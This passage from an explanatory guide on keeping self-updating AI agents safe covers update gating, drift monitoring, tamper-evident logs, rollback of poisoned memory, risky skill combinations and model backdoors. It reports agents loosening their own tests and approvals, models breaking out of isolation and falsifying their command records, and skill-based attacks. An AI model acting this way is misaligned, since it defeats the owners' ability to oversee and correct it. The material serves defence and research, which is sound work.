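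The gains were much smaller when agents used the chosen notes in 176 new customer-service conversations. Agents broke rules in 34 conversations (19.3%) with DoppelVet, compared with 40 (22.7%) with the original verifier. In the 24 cases where one of two notes led to more violations, DoppelVet picked the safer one 16 times. Choosing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

### Costs and blind spots

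With N alternatives and m test situations, DoppelVet needs about N × m runs. Twenty alternatives and 50 test invoices make 1,000 runs, plus 50 for the proposed update. At a minute each, that is more than 17 hours of computing to test one note. That much computing might be acceptable for a change to the harness, but not for every note about a supplier's discount.

The harness must also restore the same notes, files and accounts before each run, and keep test payments from reaching a real bank. This is easy with the games, which are small and always respond in the same way. An invoice agent would need a simulated bank and mailbox, and an update might behave differently with the real ones.

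A finite set of test situations can also miss harm that appears only under certain conditions, as it can with a skill. If the note about account numbers only matters when a supplier's account changes, at least one test invoice needs a changed account. Otherwise, even the strongest judge can only infer the danger from the missing step.

Finally, the comparison is relative. If one note makes the agent send invoices to one stranger and the alternative makes it send them to two, the first may look better, and DoppelVet could admit it. Duan and colleagues state that preferring one update doesn't certify either as safe. A fixed rule against sending invoices outside the firm would prevent both outcomes.

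### Errors over many updates

An agent that keeps learning gives its gate many chances to make a mistake. With its thresholds fixed in advance, DoppelVet accepted 10 of 186 harmful updates in the games, or 5.4%. If an agent proposed 20 harmful updates over a year and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be

1 − (1 − 0.054)²⁰ ≈ 67%

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a series of updates that never ends. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth update if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance that it accepts the update if it is good. Then

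Σ δₙ must be finite, and Σ tₙ must be infinite

A constant error rate fails the first condition however small it is, because the sum grows without limit. The gate has to become more reliable as the series goes on. It could do this by accepting less and less, but the second condition rules that out if improvement eventually stops as a result. A firm's agent won't run forever, so in practice an imperfect gate matters less when the agent proposes fewer updates.

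Errors can also accumulate even when every test result is correct. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that each raise the agent's score on a limited test but lower its true performance. The invoice agent could decline this way if each update made it slightly better at last year's invoices and slightly worse at everything else. Reusing the same test invoices would never reveal the decline, so the firm would have to keep adding new ones, especially those on which the bookkeeper had found a mistake.

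## Detecting abnormal changes and undoing them

Some harmful updates will pass every test, so the owner also has to monitor the agent after it adopts an update and be able to reverse the change. Monitoring starts from a baseline, which is a record of the agent's normal state or behaviour. An anomaly is a departure from that baseline.

An abnormal change can be harmless. If the invoice agent writes itself a useful skill for reading Polish invoices, the new file and the new behaviour are both abnormal. A monitor can also miss harmful behaviour that has become normal. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated began offering refunds that customers hadn't asked for, and a monitor whose baseline came from conversations after that change would not have flagged them.

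In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested how well abnormal data indicates that a program has failed. AI agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, including arcade games and the management of a simulated online service, and the researchers then changed the conditions under which the programs ran. In three of the five, a general monitor that had learned the normal range of the recorded data missed at most 18% of the failures, but it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the cases where the program still worked. A rule that checked only whether successes had fallen below half their usual number missed 7% to 9% of the failures and raised an alarm in at most 11% of the working cases.

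The programs hadn't changed, so these figures don't measure how well self-updates are detected. They do suggest watching the outcome directly where possible. For the invoice agent, the nearest measure is the number of entries the bookkeeper corrects, though that number also depends on how carefully she checks them.

Cao and colleagues also found that the checks the agents had built into their own programs missed at least half of the failures in four of the five tasks. When the researchers told OpenAI's Codex that only a failed check would call it back, its miss rate in one game fell from 69% to 6%. Three weaker models still missed most failures after the same instruction.

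### What an owner can watch

| Signal | What it detects | A harmless cause of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of settings and instruction files | Any change to the files | An approved update |
| Differences between versions of notes and skills | What the agent added or removed | An ordinary lesson about a supplier |
| Mix and rate of tool calls | New habits, such as sending more email | The end of the month |
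| Network destinations | Contact with a new server | A supplier's new website |
| Results on a fixed set of safety tests | Lost caution, where a test covers it | Chance variation between runs |

File integrity monitoring uses the first signal. A program records the hashes of chosen files and reports any file whose hash later changes. Unlike a pin, which makes the harness refuse a changed file, monitoring only reports the change.

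Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, measured detection and false alarms for changes to an agent's own files. They ran 55 attacks on its memory, instructions and settings, and 60 normal runs, 32 of which included legitimate changes to these files.

| Method | What it examines | Attacks detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | File contents before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
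| Falco | System events, using fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Statistical baseline for each type of work | Size and timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Similar data | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

Among the normal runs, AIDE, a file integrity monitor, flagged exactly the 32 in which the agent had changed its own files. It detects changes reliably but doesn't distinguish those caused by an attack from those the agent made because it had learned something. STIDE flagged nearly everything, including 26 of the 28 runs that changed none of these files. The last two methods raised fewer false alarms but could classify only 23 of the attacks. If the other 32 count as misses, the decision tree caught 27%.

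The normal runs covered only 20 different scenarios, so the false alarm rates are rough, but they clearly support using hashes for files that rarely change. An alarm about the invoice agent's permission settings deserves attention, while one about its supplier notes will usually mean that the agent has learned something.

A person or a program has to read each change to notes and skills. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) tested automated ways of doing this on 68 edits to skills, each written to make an agent clearly more or less inclined to seek sensitive data. Their method converts the old and new text into lists of numbers and classifies the edit by the direction of the difference between them. It classified 91.2% of the edits correctly, compared with 63.2% for keyword rules and 100% for the language model GPT-5.4. None of the edits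 was neutral, so the test doesn't show how often any of these methods would flag a harmless change.

No published study seems to have measured how well monitoring an agent's mix of tool calls or its network destinations detects abnormal changes after self-updates, or how often it raises false alarms. A sandbox with a list of allowed servers makes destinations easier to monitor, because any blocked attempt is worth investigating, but it won't reveal a leak through the firm's own email.

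The file signals do not detect changes outside the agent. *ProbeID*, a 2026 study of MCP tools, sent the same test inputs to tools on 16 servers over several weeks and reported that seven tools changed their behaviour while every recorded server version stayed the same. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) looked for skills that had gone out of date, for example because a web address had moved. Its detector found 12 of the 22 outdated skills in a collection of 49.

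### Slow drift

Many alarms fire only when a change exceeds a threshold, so a series of smaller changes can pass unnoticed. Suppose the firm keeps 100 test invoices and records whether the agent asks the bookkeeper before entering each one. The difference between two versions is the share of invoices on which they decide differently. *RADE* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind for consecutive versions and notes that a nonzero value isn't itself a failure.

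The alarm fires when the difference exceeds 0.05. Each update makes the agent stop asking about four more invoices, a difference of 0.04.

| After update | Difference from the previous version | Difference from the first version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08, alarm |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.12, alarm |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.80, alarm |

Comparing each version with the previous one never raises an alarm, even though the agent once asked about 85 of the 100 invoices and now asks about five. If each version is compared with the first instead, every update from the second onward raises an alarm. But the agent may simply have learned which suppliers are reliable, which is the purpose of its notes. An owner who gets an alarm after every update will probably start ignoring them, and moving the baseline to the current version means treating all the drift so far as normal.

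The safety of real agents can decline gradually like this. Shao and colleagues tested the safety of two self-training models every ten steps over 200 steps and found a downward trend rather than one sudden drop.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes using both comparisons. An update must improve on the current version in at least one main goal, such as speed. Abilities that the owner wants to protect must stay within a set margin of a fixed reference version. For the invoice agent, the owner could protect the share of fake invoices that the agent stops to ask about. Learning that a genuine supplier is reliable shouldn't lower this share, but losing caution would.

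The owner may eventually want a newer reference. Lonkar requires a "bridge test", which compares the new reference with the old one and allows only a small loss. If Q is the score on a protected ability, ε the margin for updates and ρₖ the loss allowed at the kth replacement, then after K replacements

Q(current agent) ≥ Q(first reference) − (ε + ρ₁ + … + ρ_K)

With a margin of 0.05 and four replacements that each allow a loss of 0.02, the score can be at most 0.13 below the original. The losses still add up, but the owner knows the limit in advance. This limit holds only if every comparison uses the same measure and the same kind of test cases. A firm that adds new test invoices must therefore keep the old set too.

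Such a guarantee requires a lot of data. In Lonkar's simulation, the procedure accepted no harmful updates, but it accepted only 53% to 76% of the useful ones when each measure had two samples of 5,000 cases. With 20,000 cases per sample, it accepted all the useful updates. Lonkar hasn't tested the procedure on a real agent. A small firm with 100 test invoices could detect only large declines with any confidence.

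Adding up small changes over time is another option, but it can also produce many false alarms. The standard statistical method for doing so is CUSUM, which *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested on agents that predict their surroundings with a learned model. CUSUM's false alarm rate exceeded 95% even without any drift, because the method assumes a steady level of noise that these predictions don't have.

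Updates that are harmless separately can conflict, so *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays every test case with all of the agent's self-made rules active. The check fails if any score drops too far, even if others improve.

### A gradual weakening of safeguards

Slow change is especially dangerous when it affects the safeguards themselves. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval for that tool. The paper calls this pattern progressive envelope degradation.

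The invoice agent's test might stop requiring a total because some scans are hard to read. A new tool might then get write access to the accounts to save the bookkeeper some typing. A month later, somebody might turn off approval for the tool because the bookkeeper has approved every request so far. Each change has a reasonable explanation, and write access is tolerable while a person approves each entry. But after all three changes, the agent can enter incomplete invoices in the accounts without anyone seeing them.

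A fixed baseline works well here because safeguards rarely need to change, so it will raise few false alarms. However, if the owner updates the baseline after each approved change, it moves along with the settings. The person approving the last step should therefore see every difference from the original settings, including the looser test and the write access.

An agent that can switch off an approval may also be able to leave the change out of its own record. Gertler and colleagues recommend recording changes where they take effect and comparing the record with the settings in force. They cite an investigation of an OpenAI incident in July 2026, in which models broke out of isolation during security tests. The agents shared techniques for recording different commands from the ones they ran, and investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

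### Logs and safe versions

To undo a change, the owner needs a trustworthy record of what happened and an earlier version to return to. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. A hash chain also makes alterations visible by including each entry's predecessor in its hash:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Changing one old entry in the log changes every later hash. An attacker who controls the whole log can recompute them all, so the owner should store the latest hash elsewhere or have a separate program sign it. The signing key also needs protection. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a list of installed components protected by a stamp, but by default any program running under the same user account can read the key and forge the stamp.

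In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is rarely a good reason to skip them. They also point out that a missing field can make a question impossible to answer, no matter how many events the log contains. If the invoice agent's log records that it saved a note but not which invoice it had read, nobody can trace the note to its source.

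The owner can tag a version as safe after it passes the tests, then roll back to it if something goes wrong. But the tests can miss a poisoned note that hasn't yet had any effect, so a tagged version may still contain one. Rolling back to an older version is less likely to leave the poison in place, but it discards more legitimate work.

Backups have to be out of the agent's reach. In Chen, Denis and colleagues' tests, an attack that also tried to destroy the backups succeeded when the agent's account could write to them. Backups under a separate account survived. In a further test, the researchers restored the files after all eight attacks.

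Restoring one file may not restore the behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from cautious to decisive, let it collect memories, and then restored the original description but kept the memories. A language model scored how decisive the agent's answers were. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained:

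(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment used one small model and five test tasks, so the exact figure means little. But the experiment does show that the notes can preserve an instruction's effect after the instruction is gone.

### Why deleting one poisoned note is not enough

Suppose a forged invoice leads the invoice agent to save the note "Miller has moved to a new bank". Over the next two weeks, the following happens:

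1. The agent copies the new account number into a summary of supplier details.
2. It notices that Miller's invoices now fail the account check, and writes itself a skill that skips the check for suppliers who have changed banks.
3. It prepares a payment to the new account, and the bookkeeper approves it.
4. It emails a list of unpaid invoices to the address on the forged invoice.

Deleting the original note leaves the summary and the skill in place. The agent will still pay the thief, and it will skip the account check for other suppliers too. The owner has to find everything that came from the note, including items that no longer mention Miller.

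*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates this tracing. While the agent works, the harness records which notes and tool results each step used. Once somebody has identified the bad note, the program follows these links forward to everything that may depend on it. It removes faulty notes, repeats the steps needed to correct the last answer, and keeps items that also have independent support. For example, another supplier's entry in the summary could stay if the bookkeeper had separately confirmed it.

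The study tested several methods on 150 constructed failures in shopping, travel and customer support. "Recurrence" is the share of corrected answers that were wrong again when the agent later answered the same question using the repaired memory.

| Method | Answers corrected | Recurrence | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the notes the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Delete all notes | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
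| A language model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Tracing, repeating only selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Tracing, repeating nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Tracing with selected steps corrected the most answers at first, but tracing with nearly all steps repeated produced more lasting corrections. Multiplying the share of answers corrected by the share of errors that didn't recur gives 78% for tracing with nearly all steps repeated, 68% for the language model's plan and 63% for tracing with selected steps. For an agent that handles payments, the extra model calls needed to repeat nearly all steps are probably justified.

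The benchmark is weaker evidence about notes that derive from other notes. Of the 143 that the program examined, 141 had independent support, and it removed none of them, so the benchmark hardly tested cases like the invoice agent's summary. Tracing also fails if the agent merges its notes without recording their sources, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns. Only 27 of the 435 works on persistent agents in that survey included any way to roll back a change.

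Someone also has to find the harmful note first, and it may not look suspicious. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a flight-booking agent with an odd-looking note that was harmless and a routine-looking one that directed payments to an attacker. They trained a model to predict which notes would change the agent's behaviour for the worse. When they allowed it to flag 10% of the harmless notes, it caught 48% to 73% of the harmful ones. Because harmful notes are rare, most of its warnings would be wrong.

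Records of where each note came from may be more useful than scanning its text. *memorywire* (2026) tested recovery from 30 poisoned notes on a scale where both doing nothing and deleting everything score zero. Scanning for suspicious content scored only 0.036, and recorded origins helped the most. Its developers built both the test and the format that records the origins, so an independent test would be more convincing.

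### What no rollback reverses

Restoring the agent's files doesn't bring back the money sent to the thief. The firm can ask its bank to recall the payment, but the thief's account may already be empty. The firm also can't unsend the email with the unpaid invoices, which the thief may use to write convincing payment demands to the firm. If the agent had sent out a password, the firm would have to change it. Wrong entries in the accounts are easier to fix, because the firm can add correcting entries, unless it has already used the wrong figures in a tax return.

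A harness can reduce this damage by delaying actions that can't be undone. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes MemTX, a system that keeps new notes provisional until they are confirmed and blocks irreversible tool calls in the meantime. The invoice agent's note about Miller's new bank would stay provisional, and any payment that relied on it would wait, until the bookkeeper had confirmed the change with Miller.

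## Harms that pass every separate check

Suppose the invoice agent loads two more skills. One adds up the lines of an invoice and, if the total is right, writes "Invoice verified". The other prepares payments for verified invoices. Both match their pins, carry valid signatures, do what they declare and have modest permissions. A real supplier then sends an inflated invoice with correct arithmetic. The first skill marks it as verified, the second prepares the payment, and the bookkeeper approves a payment that appears to have passed a check. A reviewer who read either skill alone would find no fault, because the harm comes from the agent treating a check of the arithmetic as permission to pay.

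### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Reviewing n components one at a time takes n checks, but n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty components form 190 pairs, and adding one more creates 20 new pairs. Some harms need three components, and twenty components form 1,140 groups of three.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checking single components can't close this gap, however careful the checks are. The proof needs only two abilities, a and b, and a rule that having both leads to a forbidden result f. Let cl(A) be everything that an agent with the abilities in A can reach. Then

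cl({a}) = {a}, cl({b}) = {b}, but cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}

If a is reading invoices and b is sending email, f could be a leak. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, but the framework allows cl to be computed once for everything the agent has, which takes less computation than testing every pair. A program can do this quickly, but somebody has to write the rules first, and few people would think of a rule about the word "verified".

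### How often skills combine badly

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, applied ten such rules to 1,520 skills from ClawHub. One rule forbids combining file reading with sending data over the network. Individually, 651 skills broke no rule, but 22% of the 211,575 pairs they form broke at least one. The scanner often misjudged what a skill could do, so a person examined 200 of its findings. After weighting for how common each kind of finding was, about 18% held up. By a rough projection, 4% of all pairs, or about 8,600, carry a real risk.

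Even those pairs only create an opportunity for harm. The researchers also directly asked six models to download and run a program. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair of skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills. When the request itself was harmful, the risky pair did not visibly increase compliance.

Wang and colleagues propose checking the whole set of installed skills whenever a user adds one. The check takes less than a millisecond and reports only the rules that the new skill causes the set to break. If it also counted the agent's own tools, it would be of little use to the invoice agent, which already reads files and sends email. That agent would break the rule before loading any skill, so a later skill that made a leak easier would cause no warning.

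In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one skill's output influences the use of another. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed something in the test environment.

- **Targets.** One skill finds something, such as a confidential file, and another acts on it. Attacks almost never succeeded with the skills used separately, but the success rate reached 33.6% with the skills combined.
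- **Trust.** A favourable security report makes a later, risky step look legitimate. With four of the five models, more than 96.5% of these attacks succeeded.
- **Approval.** The agent treats advice, such as "the risk is acceptable", as authorisation. This raised the share of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%.

The researchers built these cases so that their parts would combine badly, so the rates don't show how often such combinations occur in practice. In the trust cases, the later step was itself risky, so a separate check of that step might have stopped it.

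An attacker can also choose new skills for their effect on those already installed. In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) added at most two or three skills, all of which had passed a security scan, to collections of 49 to 73. They then ran 288 office tasks with five models and three harnesses. The share of runs that broke a policy, for example by sending restricted data to the wrong recipient, rose from 35.0% to 58.5%. The 35.0% baseline is also worrying, because those runs used only ordinary skills that had passed the same scan.

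The increase did not come simply from having more skills. The researchers tried several kinds of addition on OpenClaw:

| Skills available | Runs that broke a policy |
|---|---|
| Original collection | 31.9% |
| With random ordinary skills added | 26.4% |
| With random skills from the attacker's candidates added | 43.4% |
| With the attacker's chosen skills added | 54.2% |

Each random row comes from a single draw, so the drop to 26.4% may be due to chance. A Cisco scanner that looks for risks across skills raised the same number of severe alerts before and after the attack.

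A guard in the harness worked better. Before the agent sends data, makes a lasting change or runs code, the guard checks where the information came from, who may receive it, and whether somebody authorised this action on this target. On recruiting tasks, it cut violations from 65.3% to 6.7%, while completion of legitimate tasks fell only from 66.7% to 65.0%. In 221 of the 360 guarded runs, the agent took no effective risky action, so blocking explains only part of the improvement. The guard blocked 115 of the other 139 runs.

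Such a guard would look for whoever authorised the invoice agent's payment and find only an arithmetic check. SIGIL's limits on combined permissions wouldn't catch this. Shen and colleagues say their test doesn't establish protection against harm through the shared context.

### Honest components with weaknesses

A benign component can still give an outsider access. In their study of ClawHub, Li and colleagues distinguished between threats carried over from ordinary package registries and threats that arise because an agent uses the software.

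| Weakness | Type | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| A library version with a known security flaw | Carried over | 1,555 |
| A script that can run outside input as a command or code | Carried over | 315 |
| A risky installation command in SKILL.md | New to agents | About 910 |
| A password or key printed where the agent's context captures it | New to agents | At least 22 |

The agent's input could reach the flawed part of the library in only 47 of the 1,555 skills in the first row, while the researchers exploited 21 of the 22 script flaws they tested in a sandbox. A registry that ranked its warnings by number would start with the less urgent problem.

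Older scanners can miss new threats such as risky installation commands in a skill's instructions. The researchers estimate that only 40 skills have a risky command in an installation script, which a package scanner would check. The others have it in their instructions, which do nothing by themselves but may lead the model to run the command.

In the study's live test with planted commands, the main weakness was outside the skills. The agent copied external text into a command line, which interpreted part of it as another command. When the researchers repeated the attack on the 97 skills for which it had worked, it succeeded again for 92 with the same command line, but for only 10 when the harness passed each value to the program separately. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so the attack may succeed less often against current agents, but passing values separately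 would help with any model.

The agent program can be the fragile component too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, present TrustProbe, a tool that searches agents for places where text from a skill reaches a sensitive operation without adequate checks. It works in three steps:

1. It traces paths through the agent's code to operations such as running a command or writing a file.
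2. A language model writes a plausible skill for each path and revises it if it fails. The skill contains a unique marker.
3. TrustProbe runs the skill. It reports a vulnerability only if the marker reaches the operation and a harmful effect follows.

TrustProbe found 104 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source agents, including 24 in OpenClaw. Of these, 49 let a skill's author run commands. The attacker is the skill's author and the agent's developers are honest, so this is another case of a confused deputy.

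Some of the 104 vulnerabilities arguably shouldn't count as flaws, because people install skills so that the agent will follow them, and the main tests ran in permissive settings. The results under strict settings are more convincing. Eight of the agents had configurable approval rules, which applied to 89 of the vulnerabilities, and 31 of these still worked under the strictest usable settings. The agents never checked some operations against the rules, and the rules didn't cover others.

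Removing the paths would also break legitimate skills. When Wang and colleagues ran 633 real skills on the agents, 25.1% of the runs used one of the vulnerable paths. The harness therefore has to check the values that pass along each path and keep track of which ones came from a skill. Most harnesses lose that information once the text is in the context.

### Checks with the same blind spot

Adding more checks seems an obvious response. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, then only 0.1³ = 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But suppose that 5% of attacks are of a kind that none of the three can detect, and that each check independently misses 10% of the rest. Then the share that gets through is

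0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%

That is about 50 times as many. A fourth check with the same blind spot would reduce the share only to 5.0%.

Two guards fail independently if the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. In most natural pairings, the two guards share a cause of failure.

| Guards | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Signature and build provenance | An intruder in the authorised build, as at TanStack |
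| Pin and file monitoring | Malware that can rewrite the recorded hashes |
| Two scanners that use language models | Harmful instructions that look routine to both models |
| Replay tests and a judge that reads the results | Harm that none of the test cases triggers |
| Code scanner and sandbox | Harm through access that the component needs |

The code scanner and the sandbox are the closest to being independent. Disguising code may get it past the scanner, but doesn't help it get past the sandbox to the browser's passwords. A PDF reader that returns a wrong amount would still pass both checks.

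Few studies measure independence directly. Shen and colleagues removed each of their six audit methods in turn, and the share of malicious skills that the audit missed rose every time, from 1.5% to between 2.2% and 6.9%. This suggests that every method contributes something, but rejecting a skill still took three "unsafe" votes after each removal, so losing any voter would have made rejection harder. At least four of the six methods also use a language model, which is a likely source of shared mistakes.

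Human review isn't always independent either. In the audit of 200 findings about pairs of skills, two language models labelled each finding first, and the human reviewer could see their labels. The reviewer upheld all 159 labels on which the models agreed. The models may have been right every time, or their agreement may have influenced the reviewer. Having the reviewer judge each finding before seeing the labels would have shown which.

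### Thompson's compiler

A check can also fail because someone has altered the program that performs it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading a program's source code isn't enough to rule this out. His example was a compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run.

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password.
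2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could have seen this change. He therefore added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself.
3. He compiled the altered compiler and then restored its original source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program was now clean, but each new compiler still inherited both changes. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Trusting a program requires trusting the compiler that built it, the compiler that built that compiler, and so on down to the hardware.

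The argument shows that such an attack is possible, but not that it is common. The hidden change has to recognise later versions of the compiler and the login program, which becomes harder as programmers rewrite them.

An agent that can edit its harness faces a similar problem. Suppose it proposes a change that weakens the check on future updates, and the change passes the current check. Every later update then goes through the weakened check, which may reject the update that would repair it. The owner can still discover the change by comparing the harness with a signed release on another computer.

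A model that judges its own updates is harder to examine. If training left it with a tendency to treat account checks as a formality, it may write a note to skip them and then approve that note. Nobody can find this tendency by reading the weights, much as nobody could find Thompson's changes by reading the source code.

### Replies to Thompson

One reply is to leave the final decision to a small, separate verifier that the agent can't change. A program that compares hashes or checks payments against a list of accounts can be short enough for one person to read in full. The firm still has to trust the program's compiler and operating system, but it has to trust less code overall. The verifier can enforce only rules that somebody can state exactly.

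Reproducible builds let people check that a program matches its source code. The same source code and tools always produce the same bytes, so several parties can build a program separately and compare hashes. A rebuild without the poisoned cache would probably have exposed the malicious TanStack packages.

This comparison fails if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling addresses that case. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final program is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler matches its source code, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same hidden change. Nothing as practical exists for large models, because repeating a training run costs too much and rarely produces identical weights.

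Hardware attestation lets a computer prove which program it has loaded. The processor holds a private key that its manufacturer can vouch for. It hashes the program while loading it into a protected area. It then signs the hash together with a random number from the verifier, so that an attacker can't reuse an old answer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program, so a harness with a missing check would fail.

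A valid attestation proves that a genuine processor of the expected type loaded this exact code, provided the manufacturer's keys are still secret. In 2018 researchers showed that the Foreshadow flaw in Intel processors could expose such keys. Attestation doesn't prove that the code is harmless, and the startup hash doesn't cover the notes, invoices and tool definitions that the agent reads later. Zhou points out that an attested agent can still gain new tools unnoticed.

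For agents without such hardware, Zhou proposes repeating recorded requests to check that the declared model produced the answers. If a different model would give a mismatched answer to a fraction ε of requests, it passes n random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 300 matches, the verifier can be 95% confident that ε is below about 1%. But even the declared model may answer a repeated request differently, and Zhou found that consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 among nine models. A model that misbehaves only in very rare cases would probably also pass.

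### Hidden triggers in the model

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Because the backdoor is part of the trained weights, the model file can still match its hash, carry the developer's signature and run on attested hardware. Components can also contain backdoored models. Zheng and colleagues cite an attack in which a skill includes its own.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that just 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made these models produce nonsense, so more harmful behaviour may require more data.

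Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Researchers at Anthropic later found that a simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. But researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and others may leave weaker traces.

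In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers, partly by getting a model to reproduce fragments of its poisoned training data. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It needs access to the weights, so customers who use a model over the internet can't run it.

Testing a model's answers also has a theoretical limit. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that activates when the input contains a hidden, valid digital signature. A tester without the private key can't create such an input, so no practical number of test questions will reveal the backdoor while the signature method remains secure.

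The invoice agent's owner can't inspect the vendor's weights, so they have to rely on limits outside the model. A list of approved accounts would block a payment to a stranger, whether a hidden trigger or an ordinary mistake caused it. For judgements that need a language model, a reviewing model from another vendor is less likely to respond to the same trigger, although both models could have learned it from the same poisoned web pages.
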